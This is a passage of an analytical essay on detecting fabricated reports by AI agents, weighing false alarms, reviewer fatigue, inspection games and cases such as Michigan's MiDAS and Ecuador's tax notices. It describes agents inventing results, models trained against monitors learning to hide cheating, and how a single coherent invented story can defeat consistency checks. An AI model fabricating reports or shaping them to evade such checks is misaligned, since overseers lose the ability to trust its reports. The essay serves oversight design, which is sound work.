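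False alarms also add up within a report. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined programs that scan tool outputs for instructions planted by an attacker. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs in a set of agent tasks, which would have stopped 69.1% of those tasks. Its false-positive rate on web pages and emails was about 1% or less, so an overseer should measure false alarms on agents' own honest records. If a consistency check wrongly flags 4% of honest values, and its errors are independent, an honest report with 20 values has a 56% chance of at least one flag. To keep that chance at 4%, the check could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of honest values.

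### When a flag justifies acting

Let p be the probability that a flagged report is fabricated. C(false alarm) is the cost of acting on an honest report, and C(miss) is the extra loss from leaving a fabricated report alone instead of acting on it. Acting is worthwhile if p × C(miss) is greater than (1 − p) × C(false alarm), which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

Suppose an undetected fabrication does $1,000 of damage on average. Rerunning the tool costs $1, half an hour of a reviewer's time costs $50, and replacing an honest report that the overseer threw away costs $4,000. The overseer pays for the rerun or the review even when the report is fabricated, so the table subtracts that cost from C(miss).

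| Response | C(false alarm) | C(miss) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the tool | $1 | $999 | 0.1% |
| Send the report to a reviewer | $50 | $950 | 5% |
| Discard the work | $4,000 | $1,000 | 80% |

These amounts are invented, but the thresholds will usually come in this order. With a base rate of 1%, a single flag means a 19% chance of fabrication, which justifies a rerun or a review but not discarding the work. A flag from a second independent check raises the chance to 84%, which just about justifies discarding it. With a base rate of 0.1%, the first flag means a 2% chance and justifies only a rerun.

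Penalising the agent should require a higher probability of fabrication than discarding one report, because a mistaken penalty can affect everything the agent does afterwards. That harm is hard to express in dollars.

The thresholds also assume that the response to an alarm always works. If a rerun or a reviewer catches only half of the fabrications, the threshold for using it doubles.

The number of reports that people can review often limits how many the check may flag. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an earlier set-up in which people could review only 2% of an agent's runs. With a base rate of 1%, the check above flags 4.9% of reports. To reach 2% without losing recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 4% to 1.1%. Raising the threshold for a flag may not achieve this. If a language-model judge gives its highest suspicion score to 3% of honest reports,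 any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 3% of honest reports.

### Duplicate registrations and double votes

Public agencies have matched records on a large scale to look for people who cheat, such as Americans who vote twice in the same election. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated how often this happened in the 2012 presidential election and assessed the drawbacks of preventing it.

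The researchers started with a national file of 126 million vote records, in which about three million pairs shared a first name, last name and date of birth. Removing records with doubtful birth dates left 104 million records and 763,133 such pairs. The researchers then estimated how many pairs would match by coincidence, allowing for the fact that names change in popularity over time and that women called June are often born in June. About 97% of the matching votes came from different people. The remainder, scaled up to the whole country, suggested one double vote for every 4,000 votes.

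Even that is probably too high. One state politician seemed to have voted in both North and South Carolina in 2004 because his mother had signed the poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. Goel and colleagues calculated that a clerical error rate of 1.3% could explain nearly all the apparent double votes. When they compared Philadelphia's poll books with its electronic records for the 2010 election, they found that 1% of the people who had not voted were recorded as having voted.

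To estimate the cost of prevention, they used a list of registrations in Iowa that matched one in another state on name and date of birth. A consortium of states called Crosscheck had produced the list. For 34,900 of the pairs, both states knew the last four digits of the voter's social security number, which were the same in 25,987 pairs. These pairs almost certainly were one person registered twice:

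| Registrations used to vote in 2012 | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 7 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 |
| Only the other one | 9,430 |
| Neither | 14,008 |

Crosscheck recommended cancelling the earlier registration in such pairs. That would have prevented at most seven double votes and impeded 2,542 apparently legitimate votes, or more than 300 for each double vote prevented. The earlier registration is often the one in use, because a voter may move away and come back, and some states change the registration date whenever they update a record.

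The ratio gets worse when social security digits aren't compared. Indiana's law required officials to cancel the earlier registration if the name and date of birth matched. By the paper's counts, such a rule would also have affected 3,154 votes in pairs that belonged to two different people, bringing the total to about 800 votes affected for each double vote prevented.

Iowa's list is not a random sample, and a voter whose registration disappears can sometimes still vote. But Goel and colleagues say the harm would far exceed the benefit even if double voting were ten times as common. About three quarters of the pairs with known digits belonged to the same person, so the matching was mostly right. The mistake was treating duplicate registrations as a sign of fraud, when nearly all of them belonged to people who had moved.

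### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. In many cases the software made the finding of fraud without any human involvement. According to Justia's summary of the court case *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software followed logic trees in which failing to return a questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

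The agency also compared claims with wages reported by employers, a consistency check in the sense used here. Employers reported wages by quarter, so the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and then claimed benefits. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming benefits. Both records are true, and they conflict only because the agency assumed even pay. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

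The final official review covered 62,784 fraud findings that the people accused had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and passed to an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The better-known figure of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

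The 85% is the share of accusations that were wrong. The agency did not publish the share of honest claimants that MiDAS accused. Human involvement seems to have helped, although investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the findings with human involvement were still wrong.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave two different explanations for the errors. Partway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, it attributed 72% of the reversals to wage averaging (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In its final statement, which covered all the cases, the agency said that most of the people cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, the computer often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud.

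The state took money from the wages and tax refunds of people it wrongly accused, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). If only 15% of accusations are right, automatic penalties make sense only if missing a fraud does at least 5.7 times as much harm as punishing an innocent person (85 divided by 15). That seems unlikely for unemployment benefits.

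The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, later refunded more than $20.8 million, and settled two lawsuits. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) presents the first settlement as largely confirming reforms the agency had already made. A court gave final approval to the second settlement, for $20 million, in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). By then, a ruling had excluded everyone from whom the state had first taken money before 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims.

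### Reviewers who stop paying attention

The simplest harm from falsely accusing an AI agent is that it wastes reviewers' time. At half an hour each, the 4,870 flags in the first example would take 2,435 hours to review, including 1,980 hours spent on honest reports.

Reviewers may also stop reading carefully when nearly every flag is false. The closest measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which shows permission prompts asking the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Each session included a normal prompt whose command had been replaced with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

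The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A permission prompt resembles a flag with very low precision, because almost every prompt is for something harmless, but it is not an accusation. Real users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

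If reviewers caught as few fabrications as the testers caught dangerous commands, the threshold for sending a report to a reviewer would rise from 5% to 37%. If they caught only 5% of fabrications, a $50 review would prevent $50 of damage on average, even if every flagged report were fabricated. False alarms can therefore make true alarms less useful too, though no experiment has measured this for fabrication flags.

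*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a message to an engineer include the outcome at stake, a question the engineer can answer in one line, and the reason the system can't decide for itself. The test of success is that engineers "should not learn to ignore the messages". The guide also recommends having people judge flagged cases to estimate the false alarms, which would let an overseer estimate the precision of the flags. To estimate recall, someone would also have to check a sample of unflagged reports.

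### Honest work thrown away

If a flag automatically blocks a report, false alarms throw away good work. An early monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues rejected nearly as many correct answers as wrong ones. Similarly, most of the numbers that Alfaqeeh's checker left uncertified were traceable, and an overseer who discarded every uncertified number would lose them.

Even Kaynar's improved monitor reduced correct answers for one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They fell by 5.7 percentage points, while fabrications fell by 6.9. If an honest admission of failure counts as neutral, the monitor is worth using with this agent only when a fabrication does at least 0.83 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is probably true for most uses, but not all. One known fault was that the monitor sometimes rejected a correct answer because it had recomputed the wrong quantity, for example when the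 task asked for a converted total.

### Penalties that discourage detail

False alarms could do the most harm through their effect on training, but the evidence for this is indirect. In reinforcement learning, a program called a verifier scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Researchers in this field call the rejection of a correct answer a false negative, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines the term this way. An overseer looking for fabrication would call the same error a false alarm.

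*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. The models still improved, but took longer. A Qwen model began to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models learned to avoid whatever led to rejection, even though the language of an answer had nothing to do with whether it was correct.

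By analogy, penalties for flagged values could teach honest agents to report less detail. Suppose a check wrongly flags 4% of honest values. An agent that reports 20 values, each with a run number, has a 56% chance of a penalty, while an agent that reports only one has a 4% chance. Training would then favour the second agent, although both are honest and the first is much easier to check. Agents might also learn to write "about 81%" instead of 81.2%, or to leave out the job number. Nobody appears to have tested this on agents' reports.

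Some honest behaviour might never earn a reward. If a check flags every report about live inventory levels because the numbers keep changing, the agent gets the same penalty whatever it writes and learns nothing about honesty from those tasks. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* makes the same point about a verifier that rejects every answer in one subject.

Some errors are less harmful. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that models can learn from noisy rewards. Errors that fall at random on all honest reports would presumably slow learning without favouring any style of report. The dangerous errors depend on something the agent can change, such as how much it reports or how it words a result. *TinyV* (2025) found that ordinary answer checkers often make this kind of error, rejecting correct answers because of their wording.

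An overseer could reduce the risk by penalising an agent only after a rerun or a person has confirmed the fabrication, and by treating a missing run number as a separate fault. Both ideas are untested.

### Cheap rechecks

The best reply to these worries is that a flag can trigger another check instead of an accusation. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 2% of flags are right, but rerunning the tool for all 4,087 flagged reports would cost $4,087 and expose up to 91 fabrications, at about $45 each. Sending the same reports to reviewers would cost over $2,200 per fabrication found, more than the $1,000 of damage that finding it would prevent.

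Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code works on this principle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast first stage decides whether to block each action without writing out any reasoning. If it decides to block, a second stage looks at the same information again and reasons about it. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted:

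| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

(No whole number out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.)

If 1% of actions were unwanted, the second stage would raise precision from 10% to 68%. It also more than doubles the number of misses, although the 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. The two stages are far from independent because they use the same model and the same information.

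Anthropic writes that the remaining false alarms are "survivable" because each usually leads to only one retry. The agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Kaynar's improved monitor, which also allowed a second attempt, increased correct answers for three of the four agents.

These figures show that a second check can remove most false alarms, but not how well it would work in detecting fabrication. The Claude Code classifier never sees tool outputs, so it can't tell whether an agent got a job number from a query or made it up.

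Rechecking a report is also not always easy. Rerunning a training job can take a day, a live database may have changed, and repeating a payment would pay someone twice. Michigan's agency could have settled many of its wage cases by asking employers for a weekly breakdown, but it found that employers were often slow to provide one. When overseers can't recheck a flagged report, they may have to label it unverified, which harms an honest agent much less than a penalty does.

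## Whether agents can learn to pass the checks

The sixth premise is that agents do not learn to pass the checks. The calculations so far use fixed error rates for each check, but a check that finds 91% of fabrications today may find far fewer in a year, after developers have trained new agents.

### Three routes to evasion

An agent could deliberately evade a check by working out which records the overseer compares and making its fabricated outputs agree with them. None of the studies described so far reports an agent doing this, although few of them looked for it.

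Training can have the same result without any plan. If a developer cuts an agent's reward whenever a check flags its report, training favours any report the check doesn't flag, including fabrications it misses. Earlier work summarised in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide misconduct. But in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a model that had learned to conceal its cheating on programming tasks cheated much less after further training, and the share of tasks it really solved rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

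Developers can also end up with evasive agents through selection, even if they never train on the check. Suppose they train several models, run the check on all of them, and release the one with the fewest flags. That model may be the most honest, or it may be the one whose fabrications the check is worst at finding. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* describes training runs that differed only in their random seed. Some of the resulting models seldom cheated and others cheated almost all the time, but the monitor gave both the same low score.

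If a check misses some fabricated outputs, an overseer should expect training and selection to favor agents that produce them. Unlike deliberate evasion, this can happen without any agent intending to deceive.

### The burden of a consistent story

The main reason to think evasion is hard is that a false account has to agree with many records. Suppose ten other records relate to the invented 81.5% for seed 3, such as the run's start time, its duration, its training curve and the size of the saved model. If each record independently has a 0.8 probability of agreeing with the invented figure by chance, the probability that all ten agree is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With twenty records, it is about 1%. An honest agent doesn't have this problem, because all its records describe a run that took place.

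Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the agent invents each record separately. An agent could instead settle on one story, in which the run started at 15:10, took 40 minutes and reached 81.5%, and derive every record from it. That satisfies all ten links at once. If the agent does this in a share s of cases and otherwise invents each record separately, all ten links hold with a probability of

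s + (1 − s) × 0.8^10.

If s is 0.5, that is 55%, and doubling the number of links only lowers it to 51%. Madoff's trade confirmations and account statements agreed with each other for the same reason. A single link to a record the agent can't write, such as the harness's log, is more useful against a coherent story than any number of links among the agent's own records.

An agent can easily keep a story coherent within one run, because the model can reread everything it has written so far, but doing so across several runs is harder. A new run normally starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent can repeat an earlier invention only if it finds a record of it, for example in a shared file, or if the model tends to invent the same thing each time. Chatbots seem to have repeated Williamson's phantom paper because of this tendency. But a model is much more likely to invent the same plausible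 title twice than the same job duration to the second.

Agents with overlapping work would also need to coordinate. If one agent invents a stock level, any other agent that reports on the same product has to learn the invented figure and repeat it, and one honest query would expose them both. An overseer who controls the harness can see much of this coordination, since it has to pass through files and messages. The overseer could also stop runs from sharing memory, but honest agents would do worse without it.

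Experiments with people suggest that consistency alone is a weak test. According to *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, earlier studies of repeated interviews found liars as consistent as truth-tellers, presumably because liars take care to repeat their first story. To make repetition harder, the researchers asked focused questions, told participants not to delay their answers, left a longer gap between the interviews, and didn't tell them there would be a second one. The liars were then less consistent than the truth-tellers and gave more evasive answers. Contrary to what the researchers expected, contradictions about minor details were no better at identifying liars than contradictions about central ones.

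An agent that can reread its first report should find it easier to repeat a story than any of these participants did.

### Questioning witnesses separately

Two people who share a false story can contradict each other even if each is self-consistent. Suppose two suspects falsely claim to have had lunch together. They have agreed on the restaurant and the food, but not on which of them sat nearer the door. If a detective questions them in the same room, the second can copy the first's answer. In separate rooms each has to guess, whereas people who really had lunch there can both remember.

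The review *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment of this kind. Interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed less than truthful pairs, but only on unexpected questions, such as those about spatial details. The researchers could use these answers to identify liars and truth-tellers with 60% to 80% accuracy. Most later studies, including some with children, had similar results, though in one the truthful groups were more consistent on expected questions too.

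Unexpected questions may not help a human interviewer much. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, found that interviewers who asked such questions still judged truthfulness no better than chance. An overseer might do better by having software compare the answers than by judging who sounds honest.

Separate questioning makes most sense when several agents took part in the same work. If one agent launched the seed 3 job and another watched its progress, the overseer could ask each how many times the job restarted and which warning came first. They must not share files or messages while they answer. Both must also have been able to see the answers during the run, or honest agents will disagree too.

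### Proofs with two provers

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) describes a formal version of the separate rooms. Two provers with unlimited computing power try to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a mathematical claim is true. The provers can plan together beforehand, but once the questions begin they can't communicate or see each other's conversations with the verifier. Honest provers must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim more than two thirds of the time, and no pair of provers may convince the verifier of a false one more than a third of the time. Repeating the procedure can make both kinds of error as rare as desired.

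Babai, Fortnow and Lund explain in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* how a second prover helps. The verifier asks the first prover all the questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. If there were only one prover, it could adapt each answer to the earlier questions. The second prover sees only one question, so its answer can't depend on the others. To be sure of agreeing with it, the first prover must also answer as if from a fixed table. If it departs from the table on just one of 100 questions, the verifier has a one-in-100 chance of noticing. If it does so in each of 500 rounds, its chance of going undetected is below 1%.

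The table itself could be false, so the verifier also needs questions that would expose this. Babai and colleagues use a method in which each false statement forces the prover to make another. For example, a prover might claim that the values of the function h(x, y) = x + 2y add up to 8 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in x. The true formula is 2x + 2, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 6. To defend the 8, the prover has to give a false formula, such as 2x + 3.
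2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The false formula gives 13, so the prover must now defend 13 as the total of h(5, 0) and h(5, 1), which is really 12.
3. The verifier asks for h(5, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 2y + 5. The prover needs one whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 13, such as 3y + 5.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4. The prover's formula gives 17, but the verifier works out that h(5, 4) is 13 and rejects the claim.

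The prover would have escaped detection only if the verifier had picked y = 0, where the true and false formulas agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from 1,000 values, the prover has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping at each pick. This is the same argument as the one about ten links, except that a link almost never holds by chance, and the verifier checks the last one without relying on the prover. In harder cases, where the verifier can't calculate h without help, the provers also supply the values of h, and the verifier tests whether those values are consistent with each other.

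With these methods, Babai and colleagues proved that two provers can convince a verifier of any true claim in a class called NEXP. NEXP includes claims whose written proofs may be exponentially longer than the claims, so the verifier could never read them in full. The survey *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes the intuition as "it seems hard to cheat in a consistent manner".

The theorem depends on several assumptions, some of which agents could meet more easily than others:

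- The provers can't communicate during the questioning. They can share a strategy and even a list of random numbers, so two copies of one model could serve as provers. Access to the same files during the questioning would break the assumption.
- The provers can't predict the verifier's random choices.
- The claim is mathematical. "This program prints 81.5% when run on this data" could qualify, but "the shop has 14 units in stock" does not. Two agents could agree on any stock level, and no question would expose them unless the overseer had something to check it against.
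- Honest provers can do enormous calculations. An agent's ordinary report contains nothing like the formulas above, and producing them for a whole training run could cost far more than the run.

The theorem therefore supports separate questioning only by analogy, and it gives no detection rate for real agents.

### The inspection game

An agent that could evade a check may still have no reason to try, if honesty is better rewarded. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule. The field began with arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

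Suppose an agent gains b by fabricating a result if nobody catches it, and loses F if somebody does, both compared with reporting honestly. The overseer audits a share a of reports, and an audit detects a fabrication with probability d. (The model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also allows for inspections that miss offences.) On average, fabricating brings the agent

(1 − ad)b − adF.

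An agent has no expected gain from fabricating if ad, the audit share times the detection rate, is at least b/(b + F). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state that might break an arms control treaty.

If b is 1 and F is 9, the threshold is 10%. An overseer whose audits detect 90% of fabrications has to audit 11% of reports. If agents learn to avoid most of what the audits look for and detection falls to 30%, the overseer has to audit 33% of reports. If detection falls below 10%, even auditing every report isn't enough.

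False alarms weaken deterrence because honest agents can be penalized too. If an audit wrongly flags a share f of honest reports, and these receive the same penalty as fabricated ones, the share of reports audited must be at least b / (d(b + F) − fF). With a detection rate of 30%, a false-positive rate of 4% raises the required share from 33% to 38%, and a rate of 20% raises it to 83%.

The overseer also responds to incentives. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a standard version in which each inspection costs k and catching an offender is worth r. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the share of people who offend is k/r. A heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections but does not reduce offences. If the share of offenders fell below k/r, inspecting would no longer be worthwhile, so the inspector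 would inspect less and offending would become worthwhile again.

With the costs from the false-alarm example, where catching a fabrication prevents $1,000 of damage, an overseer who relied on $50 reviews would end up with a fabrication rate of 5%. One who relied on $1 reruns would end up with 0.1%. (The model assumes that an inspection always finds the offence.)

An overseer can avoid this cycle by committing to an audit rate, even when fabrications become rare. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the other side obeys the rules as long as some inspections remain. Commitment should be easier with software than with people, because a harness can audit a random 11% of reports without anyone deciding each week whether auditing is still worthwhile. Deciding at random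 for each report whether to audit it is also better than a monthly quota, which stops deterring anyone who knows the overseer has used it up.

Inspections by people are often less random than these models assume. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines from ticket inspections covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. In Avenhaus's model, the fines should have covered the whole cost. The inspectors checked passengers about as often as the model recommends, but habitual fare dodgers often recognised them in time. Avenhaus suggests this was one reason for the shortfall.

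### Whether a penalty means anything to an agent

The threat of a penalty probably doesn't deter an agent the way it deters a person. A fare dodger loses money when caught, but an agent has no money of its own and usually won't remember the penalty in its next run.

In training, a penalty is a lower reward, so it can work without the agent fearing it. Training then stops favouring fabrication over honesty at the threshold b/(b + F). But the detection rate may fall during training, so an audit share that was high enough at the start may be too low by the end.

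After training, an overseer could threaten penalties in the agent's instructions, but it is unclear how well that would work. Plain instructions not to invent anything ranged from fairly effective in Sethi's experiments to nearly useless in Kaynar's, and a threat may work differently. Penalties do matter to the company that sells the agent, since it can lose customers. The company may respond by making its agents more honest, or by choosing models that draw fewer flags, which brings back the problem with selection.

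Reducing b may be easier than increasing F. Suppose, as above, that in training an undetected fabrication earns 1, a detected one earns −9, and an honest report of failure earns nothing. With a detection rate of 90%, the developer has to audit 11% of reports. If an honest report of failure earns 0.8 instead, the required share falls to about 2%. But an agent rewarded for admitting failure may stop trying, or may claim that a tool failed when it worked, so the developer would have to check reports of failure too.

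### Firms that corrected one figure and raised another

The best evidence on how people respond to consistency checks comes from Ecuador. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies almost 8,000 notices that the tax authority emailed to firms in 2011 and 2012. The authority had added up each firm's sales from outside records, such as its customers' tax returns, credit card data and customs data. Each notice told a firm that this total exceeded the revenue it had declared and asked it to correct its tax return.

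Most firms ignored the notice. Only 11% to 19% filed a correction, depending on the year. Some emails never arrived, and the authority couldn't prosecute a firm for failing to respond unless it had delivered a notice by hand.

In two of the three rounds, the notice included the revenue that the authority had calculated. Firms that raised their declared revenue in these rounds raised it by an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and 36% of the firms that filed corrections declared exactly the authority's figure. But firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Ecuador taxes profit, which is revenue minus costs, so taxable profit rose by only 3.7 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. The notices brought in about $2 million in tax. If the firms that filed corrections had declared all the missing revenue and left everything else unchanged,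 they would have owed about $23 million more.

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake, though they can't rule out every innocent explanation. Some firms may have forgotten both the sales and the related costs, but the researchers give three reasons to doubt that this explains most of the result. Of the firms that received notices, 28% had originally declared no revenue. The added costs closely matched the added revenue even when both came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. And firms tended to choose costs that are hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

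In the other round, the notice mentioned a discrepancy without giving the authority's figure. Firms raised their reported revenue by only 36 cents per dollar of the discrepancy, and 6% of those that filed corrections matched the figure exactly. An overseer who finds a conflict could similarly ask an agent to recheck a result without telling it the expected value, since an agent that knows the value can copy it into a corrected report. Without the value, an honest agent can look it up again, but one that invented the result has to guess.

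Fish vendors in Chile adapted to government inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) arranged for government inspectors to visit randomly chosen groups of markets, varying how often they came and whether their schedule was predictable. An illegal sale carried a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings for a typical vendor. Meanwhile, researchers posing as customers tried to buy hake.

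Inspections on a predictable schedule lost their effect as vendors learned when to expect them. Frequent inspections also worked less well than infrequent ones. Vendors learned more about how the inspectors searched with each visit, and many began to hide the hake. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspections eventually work better, but the ban lasts only a month.

The risk of auditing too often depends on how the agent can learn from the audits. Once training is over, a model doesn't change between runs, so it can learn from an earlier audit only through memory or shared files. But if the developer uses the results to train the next version, that version can learn from each audit, much as the vendors learned from each visit.

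### Checks withheld from training

One response is to keep some checks out of training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. In the example, 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

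Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are aligned. If the developer runs the test only after training, discards any model that fails and tries another method, 90 of the aligned models and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failures during training, and a model can easily learn to pass, nearly all the misaligned models will pass too, and the chance stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is MacDermott's judgement of how training would probably go.

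If the developer withholds the test, only 18% of the models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. The benefit also depends on the quality of the test. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter on the post objects that the methods may all succeed or all fail together. If they all fail, one model in ten still passes, so a developer who keeps trying will eventually release a misaligned model with a good test result, and would need a different test to discover the misalignment.

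Others doubt that developers should withhold every check from training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some checks are more useful for training and others are more useful when held back, and that the choice affects how well developers can measure alignment and how much retraining costs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post from 2026, tentatively favours training on more checks, provided they are strong and varied, but acknowledges that a check is much more useful for evaluation if developers have not trained on it.

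A developer might train an agent using checks against independent records, and keep checks that compare the agent's own records with each other out of training. The surest way to match a signed receipt is to report what the tool returned, whereas an agent can make two of its own records agree by inventing a consistent story. Nobody appears to have tested this split, and false alarms in training could still penalise agents for honest detail. The withheld checks would also need different weaknesses from the ones used in training. If both rely on the same results file, an agent that has learned to pass one will probably pass the other.

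A withheld check can gradually become less effective. Each time a developer discards a model or changes the training data because of the check's results, the check influences which models are kept. This influence is much weaker than that of training directly against the check, but after many rounds the check will probably miss more fabrications than it did at first.

### Random choice and independent records

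An overseer can make planning harder for an agent by choosing checks at random, because the agent can't prepare for only the checks it expects. Suppose there are ten checks and a fabrication would pass eight of them. One check chosen at random catches it 20% of the time, and three different ones catch it 53% of the time. But random choice doesn't help against a fabrication that would pass all ten. It also doesn't keep any check out of training, because an agent will meet all ten over thousands of training tasks.

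Checks against independent records don't rely on the agent's ignorance. An agent may know exactly how signed receipts work and still be unable to forge one. The sixth premise is therefore most plausible for these checks, and least plausible for checks that only compare the agent's own records with each other.

Ecuador's tax authority also had independent records, but those for costs were incomplete, and firms shifted their adjustments to reported costs. An overseer with a receipt for every tool call should likewise expect more of the remaining fabrications to be in claims that no receipt covers, and should have people review a random sample of those claims. Carrillo and colleagues similarly say that tax authorities still need ordinary audits for whatever outside records leave out.
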